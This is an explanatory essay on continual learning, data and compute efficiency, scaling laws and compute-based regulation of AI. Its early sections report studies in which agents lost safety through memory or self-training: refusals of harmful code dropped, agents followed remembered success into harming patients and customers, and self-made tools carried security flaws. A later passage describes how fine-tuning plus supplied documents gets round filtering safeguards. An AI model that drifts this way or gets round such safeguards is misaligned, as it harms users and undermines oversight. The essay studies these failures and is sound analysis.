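In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies in its input and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced what the attacker wanted rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Unlike in the experiments on emergent misalignment, nobody had trained the agent on bad examples, and its weights had not changed. Because the agent used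 for comparison had no strategies in its input, the experiment doesn't show whether these particular strategies caused the change or whether any large block of coding advice would have done the same.

An agent can also learn the wrong aim from memories of past success. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they had received. In one, reassuring patients and suggesting deep breaths had received good feedback, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then responded the same way to a patient who had been shot. Leading models of 2025 chose actions that matched past success but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. The researchers designed the records to elicit such choices, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. They also saw similar behaviour when an agent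 built up its own record in simulated conversations with customers.

Self-training had similar effects. Several models that generated their own practice problems became less safe, and safety declined gradually in the two that the researchers followed over 200 training steps. An agent that had trained itself to use a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites, which the researchers describe as catastrophic forgetting. In over 76% of cases, agents that made and reused their own tools produced tools with potential security flaws.

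These experiments used models from 2025, and later models may resist such drift better. The results still show that a pass on a safety test applies to the particular combination of weights, memory, tools and working method that was tested. An agent's combination can change within days without anyone deciding to change it.

### Retesting, versions and rollback

The obvious response is to retest the agent after it has learned something. A drop as large as the coding agent's is easy to detect. If an agent refuses 54.4% of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses ten in a row is about 0.2%, so a ten-request check would almost certainly reveal the problem. A drop from 99.4% to 98% is much harder to detect, and a tester would need several hundred requests to distinguish it reliably from chance. Testers could run a short check after every update and a full one at intervals.

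Testing a lesson before the agent adopts it is better still. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that tests each proposed skill by running code and stores it only if it passes. Hidden tests throughout the 12 rounds then measure whether the new skills harm other kinds of work, which they sometimes do. With the same skills in memory, overall performance rose or fell depending on whether the agent could use a skill on every kind of task or only on the kind that had produced it. These checks measure how well the agent repairs code, but a developer could also include harmful requests among the hidden tests.

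Leaving such checks to the agent seems unwise. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) studies agents that inherit more memories than they have time to verify. In the earlier work it builds on, agents mostly checked memories that supported their existing plan rather than those that might have changed it.

Qin and colleagues suggest recording where each memory came from and when it applies, and revising it when new evidence appears. They worry that an obsolete instruction left in an agent's files could affect many later tasks, and that an outsider could plant a malicious one there. They didn't test such attacks or the safeguards.

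Records of origin would also help when something has to be undone. A developer who saves the whole state of an agent before each update, including its notes and tools, can restore the last version that passed its tests. The agent then loses everything it has learned since, including anything useful. The developer could instead remove only the bad lesson, but this is less certain to work. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have copied the same information into summaries, search indexes and temporary stores, so deleting the original record may not remove it. The paper proposes a score for how much information leaks after a deletion.

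All of these measures are harder to apply at scale. If a company has a million customers and each customer's agent keeps its own notes, the company has a million slightly different systems and can't run a full safety test on each one every night. It could test a sample and look closely at the agents whose memories have changed most. For sensitive work, it could make the memory read-only after testing, which would keep the system as it was but prevent further learning.

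### Correcting a system after release

Learning after release also lets people correct mistakes that testing missed. If a model with fixed weights keeps emailing clients without asking, its users have to tell it to ask first in every session or wait for the developer to train a new version. An agent with lasting memory could be corrected once and keep following the instruction. It could also learn the rules of a particular hospital or bank, which no developer could have covered in advance.

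This benefit depends on how well the agent learns. *Continual Learning Bench* includes a database that changes halfway through, which in effect tests whether the agent can be corrected, because it has to give up a belief it had good reason to hold. An agent that sticks to its first impression would also ignore a supervisor's corrections. One that rewrites its forecasts after each new score would accept corrections easily, but someone else could then mislead it just as easily.

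Safety testing also depends on where the lessons are stored. A supervisor can read a note that links refunds to good ratings, see the danger, and delete it, but nobody can yet read a lesson spread across billions of weights. On the other hand, a developer that pooled its users' experience and trained it into one shared set of weights, roughly as Patel wants, would have a single new version to test before each release. Every user would get the corrections that any one user had made, but a mistaken lesson that the tests missed would also reach everyone at once.

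## Learning from less data

A job provides few examples to learn from. A law firm may lose only a handful of cases in a year, and its lawyers learn from each one, but a neural network usually needs many examples. Data efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. Low data efficiency would limit what AI systems could learn at work even if their weights could change safely.

The difference is clearest in language. Children hear or read 2 to 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by age 13, according to estimates used in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, trained on 2 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 1.5 trillion words, or 15,000 times 100 million. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, or 270,000 times 100 million words,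 which fits the gap of five to six orders of magnitude given in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). Companies rarely publish the figure for their most capable models, but tens of trillions of tokens is a reasonable guess.

### Is the comparison with children fair?

Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps pretraining should be compared with evolution and childhood combined. The size of the genome limits how much this can explain. Its roughly 3 billion letters hold two bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total, and much of that has nothing specific to do with the brain. The genome could contain a better learning rule or a helpful initial wiring, but not the vocabulary of English. Evolution may therefore explain why children learn from less data than models do, but the gap remains, and engineers would like to know which mechanisms evolved.

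Word counts also leave out everything a child sees and touches. But blind children learn language largely without difficulty, as *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* points out, so sight can't be essential. Pictures haven't helped small language models much. In the BabyLM competition, which limits the text that models may train on, no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines in 2024, and the only such entry in 2025 also fell short. These results may reflect the models and the ready-made image data the organisers supplied more than the value of sight. A model in one 2025 workshop paper did beat the baselines by combining images and text more effectively.

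A stronger objection is that a frontier model's training covers much that a 13-year-old hasn't learned, such as pharmacology, tax law and dozens of programming languages. A fair test would measure how much text a model needs to learn what a child learns, which is roughly what BabyLM does. Its main track limits training text to 100 million words. In 2023, more than half of the text the organisers supplied was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% was written for children or suitable for them.

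The best model that year, ELC-BERT, scored 0.74 overall, while the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 scored 0.71. The whole lead came from one test, which fine-tunes a model on sentences that fit two rules at once, such as "contains an adjective" and "contains the word *the*", and then checks which rule the model learned. ELC-BERT learned the grammatical rule more often. On general language understanding, Llama 2 led by 0.84 to 0.78, although it was only given examples in its input while ELC-BERT was trained on each task. The two scored about the same at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the best small model was only about 3% below people. A hundred million words seem to be enough to learn most of English grammar, but there is much less evidence that they are enough to reach a child's understanding.

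In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out another reply from supporters of current methods. They argue that a model is trained once and then used in billions of conversations, so what matters is how quickly the finished model learns within a session. There is some support for this from GPT-6 Astra, which worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most of the human players who succeeded.

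But models need a lot of training data before they can learn quickly within a session. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, considered testing the small models with prompts instead of fine-tuning, and found that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning to emerge. They cite earlier work in which the attention heads that in-context learning relies on developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A teenager who has encountered a small fraction of that much language can learn a card game in a few rounds. In-context learning therefore makes up for poor data efficiency only after a model has been trained.

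### What more data buys

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling law that became known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. It estimates a model's pretraining loss as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss that comes from having a limited network, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink.

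Hoffmann and colleagues estimated b at 0.28, so ten times as much data roughly halves the data term (10^0.28 ≈ 1.9). With their B of about 411, the term is 0.18 at 1 trillion tokens, 0.09 at 10 trillion and 0.05 at 100 trillion. Each tenfold increase therefore adds ten times as many tokens as the last but lowers the term by about half as much.

Later researchers found problems with the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points and got a data exponent of 0.366 (standard error 0.02). *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) used a formula that treats a network's width and depth separately and got 0.34.

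| Estimate of b | Data term left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (the original) | 52% | 12 times as much |
| 0.34 (*Neural Scaling Universality*) | 46% | 8 times as much |
| 0.366 (*Chinchilla Scaling*) | 43% | 7 times as much |

The corrections make extra data more valuable, but the returns still diminish steeply. Other researchers question the formula itself. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that more flexible curves fit the Chinchilla data better, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new formula with mostly lower errors. On one data set, the new formula cut prediction error by about two-thirds for models larger than those used to fit it, but it barely improved the most distant predictions. The original paper's practical advice has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found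 that the reported model sizes didn't match the networks' described dimensions, but the key results hold under three ways of counting the weights.

### When public text runs out

The scaling law assumes that every token is new, and the supply of new text is finite. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

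Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens were about an eighth of that stock. Web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). If developers use the extra computation to increase network size and data in equal proportion, as the Chinchilla results recommend, their data doubles every year. Starting from 36 trillion tokens in 2025, they would reach about 290 trillion in 2028, in the middle of the original range. The stock could run out sooner if much of the text is too poor to use, or later if developers put more of their computation into reinforcement learning or find ways to reuse the text they have.

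### Making the same text go further

The easiest way to reuse text is to train on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same data worked almost as well as the same amount of new text, and that further passes helped less and less until they added almost nothing. Kim and colleagues found that too many passes led a network to memorise its training text, and its loss on new text rose. Muennighoff's formula for the value of repeated data does not account for this harm.

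Kim and colleagues asked how a developer should train a model with very little text and unlimited computation. They took 200 million tokens of web text, about twice as much language as a teenager has experienced, and trained networks with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights. With ordinary settings, the largest network did worse than one less than half its size. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the larger networks was about 30 times the usual one. With this stronger decay, every increase in size lowered the loss.

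The researchers improved results further with ensembles, in which they trained several networks on the same text, each with a different random start and order of examples, and averaged their predictions. Three networks of 300 million weights did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that each network learns different useful patterns in the data.

Kim and colleagues measured the gain by estimating how much text the ordinary method would need to match each result. It would need 2.09 times as much to match their best single network and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many networks of infinite size. The researchers expect the gain to persist with more data, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times less than a frontier model uses.

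These methods save data by using more computation. Training the ensemble of five took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as the Chinchilla results would recommend for 200 million tokens, estimated at six FLOP per weight per token. This may be sensible for a company that has run out of text, but a fourfold gain in data efficiency is small compared with a several-hundred-thousandfold gap.

In a more practical experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-weight Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion. However, the 73-billion-token model used the original settings, and better settings and repeated passes alone had raised a single model's score on the smaller set from 30.6% to 35.8%. Part of the 17.5-fold reduction in data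 that they report therefore comes from tuning.

The BabyLM competitions showed a similar trade-off between data and computation. In 2024, entries that used more training computation scored higher, partly because they made more passes over the text. The organisers thought that dozens or hundreds of repetitions were unlike the way children learn language, so in 2025 they limited the 100-million-word track to the equivalent of ten passes. Under that limit, no entry beat the baseline they had built from the 2024 winner. On the 10-million-word track, entries beat the baseline, and the best averaged 42.3 compared with the baseline's 37.4.

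Many teams tried curriculum learning, which presents easy text before hard text, but it mostly failed. Changing the network's design or training objective worked better. Having a larger model correct or grade the small model's writing also worked, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry using this method outperformed the models trained only on text.

### Text written by models

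Developers can also have a model write new training text. Although the model's knowledge came from the original data, its text can help by presenting the same information in a form that a network learns from more easily. SEAL, the system that writes its own study notes, learned more from its notes on a passage than from the passage itself.

Kim and colleagues got such a gain without telling the networks what to write. They had an ensemble of eight networks generate text, then trained a new network of 300 million weights on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of its size. Even when a single network generated the text, a new network of the same design trained with it did better than the first. Earlier researchers had warned of model collapse, where models get worse as they train on other models' output.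 Kim and colleagues avoided it by keeping the real text in the mixture.

Synthetic data can add new information if something outside the model checks it. A program that runs the model's code, or verifies its solution to a puzzle, rules out wrong answers that the model might have rated as correct. But this works only where such a check exists. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the same limit.

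### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning gets very little information from each attempt. If a model succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds one time in a hundred, and zero when it always fails. A long attempt at a programming task might run to 100,000 tokens and still yield no more than one bit. In pretraining, each token provides its own correction. At a loss of 2, a text of 100,000 tokens provides about 290,000 bits.

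The comparison exaggerates the difference in value between text and reinforcement learning. Most of the bits in a text concern details such as a person's name or the choice between two synonyms, while the single bit in reinforcement learning records whether the attempt succeeded, which is what the developer cares about. But that bit doesn't show which of the 100,000 tokens led to success, so simple versions of the method reward them all equally, including any mistakes. Training can separate the useful steps from the rest only by comparing many attempts.

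This is worse when successes are rare. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time and learn nothing from them. It needs about 70 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Feedback on intermediate steps, or an expert's worked answer, would provide more information per attempt, but someone has to supply it.

### Tasks that an agent can replay

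Patel concludes that this kind of training needs tasks that have a checkable result and are also "grindable", which means that thousands of copies of a model can attempt them from an identical starting point. Programming is ideal because a developer can give each copy its own version of the same software project. An online shop works less well because it would detect and block a thousand automated customers.

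Developers can build imitation online shops and email programs for models to practise on. Patel expects models to get much better at using computers once they can write faithful copies themselves, which would also be good programming practice. But nobody can build a copy of an election or a new rocket company. The result arrives after months or years, and the candidate can't run the same campaign again with one speech changed. Replaying a task is a controlled experiment in which only the agent's actions change. A learner that can't replay the task has to work out what made the difference from a few confounded cases.

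This is a strong argument against learning politics by trial and error, but politicians also learn by reading history and talking to people who have lost elections, and pretraining data includes a great deal of such material. Still, if planning skills learned on replayable tasks don't transfer well enough, as Patel suspects, progress in business, law and politics will require systems that learn much more from each case.

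### Learning human judgements from few examples

Careful human judgements are also scarce. A doctor might need an hour to assess one piece of medical advice, so developers often use quicker substitutes, such as brief human ratings or ratings from another model. A more efficient learner could train on a few hundred careful assessments instead, which would reduce the risk of rewarding answers that only look good. A hospital or a court could also teach such a system its own standards without collecting a huge data set.

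However, more rules fit a small set of examples than a large one, and the system may learn the wrong rule, as the CoinRun agent did. A learner that settles on a rule after 200 examples depends heavily on its inductive bias, so the developer would need to choose examples that rule out the likely mistakes, and to test which rule the system had learned.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Data efficiency is more clearly a problem for data filtering, which removes dangerous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, using biology questions as a safer substitute for testing knowledge of biological weapons directly. The filter first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list. It could then send these to a small language model to check whether the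 content was really a concern. The first check cleared more than 90% of documents, and the whole process added less than 1% to the computation for training.

The strictest version skipped the second check and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtered models scored no better than chance on questions that didn't show the possible answers. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning for a few hundred steps or fewer can often remove the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on relevant scientific papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models still showed substantial resistance to relearning the removed material.

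Filtering stopped working when the researchers put the removed information in the model's input. The filtered models could answer questions about the abstract of a biology paper when given it, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had removed. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the network's internal processing of dangerous material made it harder to use supplied information this way. But no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

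Filtering also seems to have little effect on how models behave. In other studies, removing toxic text didn't reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. Their models were small and less capable than other models of their size. The tests covered factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project.

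The resistance to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is partly due to how inefficiently current networks learn. O'Brien and colleagues point out that longer fine-tuning would cost an attacker little, and that the main obstacle is probably collecting good material, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars. That obstacle would be considerably smaller if networks needed only a tenth of the material.

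Learning from less data would also make the filter's mistakes matter more. Suppose 100,000 documents cover a dangerous subject and the filter catches 99% of them. A current network might learn little from the remaining 1,000, but a more efficient one might learn most of the subject from them, or use the ordinary biology that the developer wanted to keep to work out what is missing.

Companies that keep their weights private have another option, because they control what enters the model's input. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive knowledge out of the weights and storing papers containing it in a database that only trusted users' sessions can reach. With better in-context learning, a vaccine researcher with access to the database would lose less by working with a filtered model. But it would equally help anyone who obtained the same papers elsewhere and gave them to the model,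 so the company would also need to check what users supply.

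## Getting more capability from the same computation

Several of the methods that let a network learn from less text also required far more computation. Compute efficiency is how much performance a developer gains from a given number of operations. A company can usually buy more computation more easily than it can get more text, so low compute efficiency mostly results in high costs.

Training a model and running it both take computation, and the price customers pay depends on both. One of these three quantities can fall while another rises. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training computation, according to Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. But it was more expensive to use, because it cost about as much per token and wrote many more tokens per answer. Some improvements help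 with only training or only running a model. Multi-query attention makes a model cheaper to run by shrinking the KV cache, but it doesn't reduce training computation, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

### Comparing a model with a brain

Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so at that rate a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 500 times as many.

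The factor of 500 is very uncertain. Carlsmith's main method gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which puts the ratio between 5 and 50,000. Using GPT-5 instead of Grok 4 would also reduce the ratio to about 100, since GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

The two totals also measure different things. Carlsmith asked how powerful a computer would have to be to match the brain's abilities, but nobody knows how to write the software for it. A person sleeps for much of those 30 years. As with word counts, evolution and the wider range of subjects a model learns also make the comparison uneven.

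Running a model compares much better with the brain than training one does. By a common rule of thumb, producing a token takes about two FLOP per weight, so a network with 100 billion weights that produces 50 tokens a second uses about 10¹³ FLOP per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. If AI systems use computation less efficiently than people, the inefficiency is probably in how they learn.

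### How researchers measure progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Despite the name, most estimates include the effect of better data. If a new method halves the computation needed, a developer can use the same computation to reach a level that previously took twice as much, so its "effective compute" has doubled.

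Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took the Chinchilla scaling law and assumed that better methods made the effective number of weights and the effective amount of data grow exponentially. Training computation is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by tokens, so the two growth rates add up:

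1/T_compute = 1/T_weights + 1/T_data

where each T is a doubling time. For example, if effective weights doubled every 18 months and effective data every 16, effective compute would double every 8.5 months. The study's actual estimate was 8.4 months, or about 3 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. It covers only pretraining.

This method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that they don't, and that the resulting bias could be large in either direction. Epoch AI concedes that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

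Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score. They combined results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in C − D, and is 50% when the two are equal. They then assumed

C = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much capability extra computation buys and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With their averages of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, that is exp(1.77), or about 6.

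The result depends heavily on k, which could be estimated from only three families of Llama models, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family gave a gain of about 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 gave about 20×. The full range across the three families was 1× to 50×.

### Catching up with an existing model

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, measured how fast the training computation needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. For each of 13 scores on Artificial Analysis' index, he tracked how the least computation used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

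Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier because a follower knows the goal is achievable and can often use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. Such figures exclude the computation used to produce the teacher. Scher's figures also exclude the extra computation that reasoning models use when they run.

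His individual results ranged from 2 times a year to nearly 30,000. In a discussion under the post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable. He also suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of computation had raised the average. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew his objection about the two models and agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catching up.

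Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later a model could reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth. We can't tell from current scores who was closer, because the index has evidently changed. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, scores only 53 on the present version.

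### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same share of computation for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small networks with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At small scale, these innovations together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 10, while the 2024 estimate implies a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023. The savings also overlapped, with a combined gain of 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

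The Transformer was the exception. The researchers compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A developer with a small computing budget would therefore have gained much less from switching than one with a large budget.

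Extending these curves to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360 times. Switching from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and using the Chinchilla split of computation between weights and data accounts for 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from two old ones, whose benefits grew with computing budgets. But the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extend more than five orders of magnitude beyond the evidence.

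The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, an efficiency technique that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate relative to those is zero.

Better data is also part of the explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, so these gains overlapped as well. Patel and Han tested the models on fairly easy questions, and they suspect that careful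 text selection matters less for large networks, which can train on more poor text without harm.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining computation for a fixed loss | about 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | training computation for a fixed capability score | about 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Scher | least training computation that reaches an existing score | 16 to 60 times |
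| Patel and Han | small experiments with public methods and text | 1.57 times |
| Epoch AI | informal best guess for all training | about 10 times (2 to 50) |

The dependence on scale makes progress harder to foresee, because a small experiment can miss a method that would pay off in a large one. It could also make progress depend on continued spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case with the formula

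capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If A and T are both 100, raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. However, the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for a different kind of improvement.

### Falling prices and rising bills

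In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, so the cost reflects the length of a model's answers as well as its token price. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

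They isolated the technical improvement by looking at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can run them, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. This left a roughly threefold improvement per year. That matches the 2024 estimate for pretraining, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because this figure is for running models rather than training them.

Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models on these benchmarks rose by 3 to 18 times a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores rose about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant. A customer who needs only last year's ability therefore pays much less each year, while one who always wants the best model may pay more. A higher benchmark score doesn't show greater efficiency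 unless the tester also reports the cost.

### Predicting abilities from loss

An individual ability can improve much more abruptly than the loss that scaling laws predict. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%.

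Some jumps in test results come from how the test is scored. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If its success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 11% to 35% and then to 90%. Someone who measured the individual steps would have expected this improvement.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because a model's answer depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, as Schaeffer and colleagues explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.30 to 0.40, but raises that of one wrong option from 0.25 to 0.45. It now chooses the wrong option, even though it has become better at predicting the right one.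 A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong options change with scale, and the overall loss gives little information about that.

Newer methods forecast a combined score instead. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues checked what extending this trend in September 2024 would have predicted. They chose that date because it was unfavourable, as reasoning models appeared just afterwards. The forecast would have been only slightly too low for the following year.

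Turning a combined score into a forecast for one ability is harder. The method predicted scores well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse on a test involving images. When every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the scores provide little information about how difficult the tasks are. This is a serious weakness for safety because evaluators most want to foresee abilities that no model has yet shown.

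The same method could also detect a sudden change in the rate of progress. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. It is therefore better suited to prompting an investigation than to triggering a rule.

### Rules based on training computation

Some laws use training computation to decide which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can estimate how much computation training will take before it starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

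Rising efficiency weakens the link between that number and what a model can do. If a capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will need about 4 × 10²³ after three years. At a factor of 6, it will need about 5 × 10²². The catch-up rate, a factor of 16 each year, is arguably the right one here because the concern is how soon others can reproduce an existing capability. At that rate, the requirement would be about 2 × 10²¹. Hardware also gets cheaper. If the computation available per dollar doubles every two years, training that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.3 million in three years at the 3-times rate and about $160,000 at the 6-times rate.

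A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same capability, but the rule would soon apply to a great many developers. A threshold of 4 × 10²³ FLOP would already include Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model that anyone can download. To cover only the leading models, the regulator would instead have to raise the threshold, because the training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year.

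*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) defends oversight of the largest developers. As methods become more efficient, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). A developer with 100 times its rival's computation benefits from new methods too, so it usually stays ahead and encounters new dangerous capabilities first. Governments can then require it to test for these capabilities and share its findings before the capabilities spread.

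The length of this warning depends on the disputed rate of efficiency improvement. If a smaller developer's budget stays at a hundredth of the leader's, it needs about 4.2 years to reproduce the leader's result if efficiency improves threefold a year, 2.6 years if sixfold, and 1.7 years if sixteenfold. Gains that appear only at large scale would lengthen the delay, because the smaller developer would benefit less from new methods. Distillation would shorten it, so a leading company can gain time by preventing rivals from training on its model's answers. If the company publishes the model's weights, the delay disappears.

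A lead also protects other people only if the stronger model can counter the harms that weaker models make possible. A company could use its best model to find and repair software flaws before attackers with older models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would still be dangerous even after better models appeared.

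Thresholds on training compute also don't cover abilities that depend on how people run a model. A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP might gain a dangerous ability from more reasoning time or a better harness, as Astra gained points on ARC-AGI-3. A regulator would therefore also need to test the model under those conditions.

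## Reliability over repeated runs and long tasks

A model that works for longer has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and one error ruins the job, the agent will complete a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time.

Long tasks are therefore a hard test of reliability. A reliable system behaves consistently, tolerates small disturbances, signals when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe failures.

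### When one mistake is enough

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used this arithmetic in a 2023 debate to argue that models which write one token after another are "doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, identify two assumptions behind the argument. The chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and the model never corrects itself. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that the model completes with probability s is then

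H = ln(s) / ln(p)

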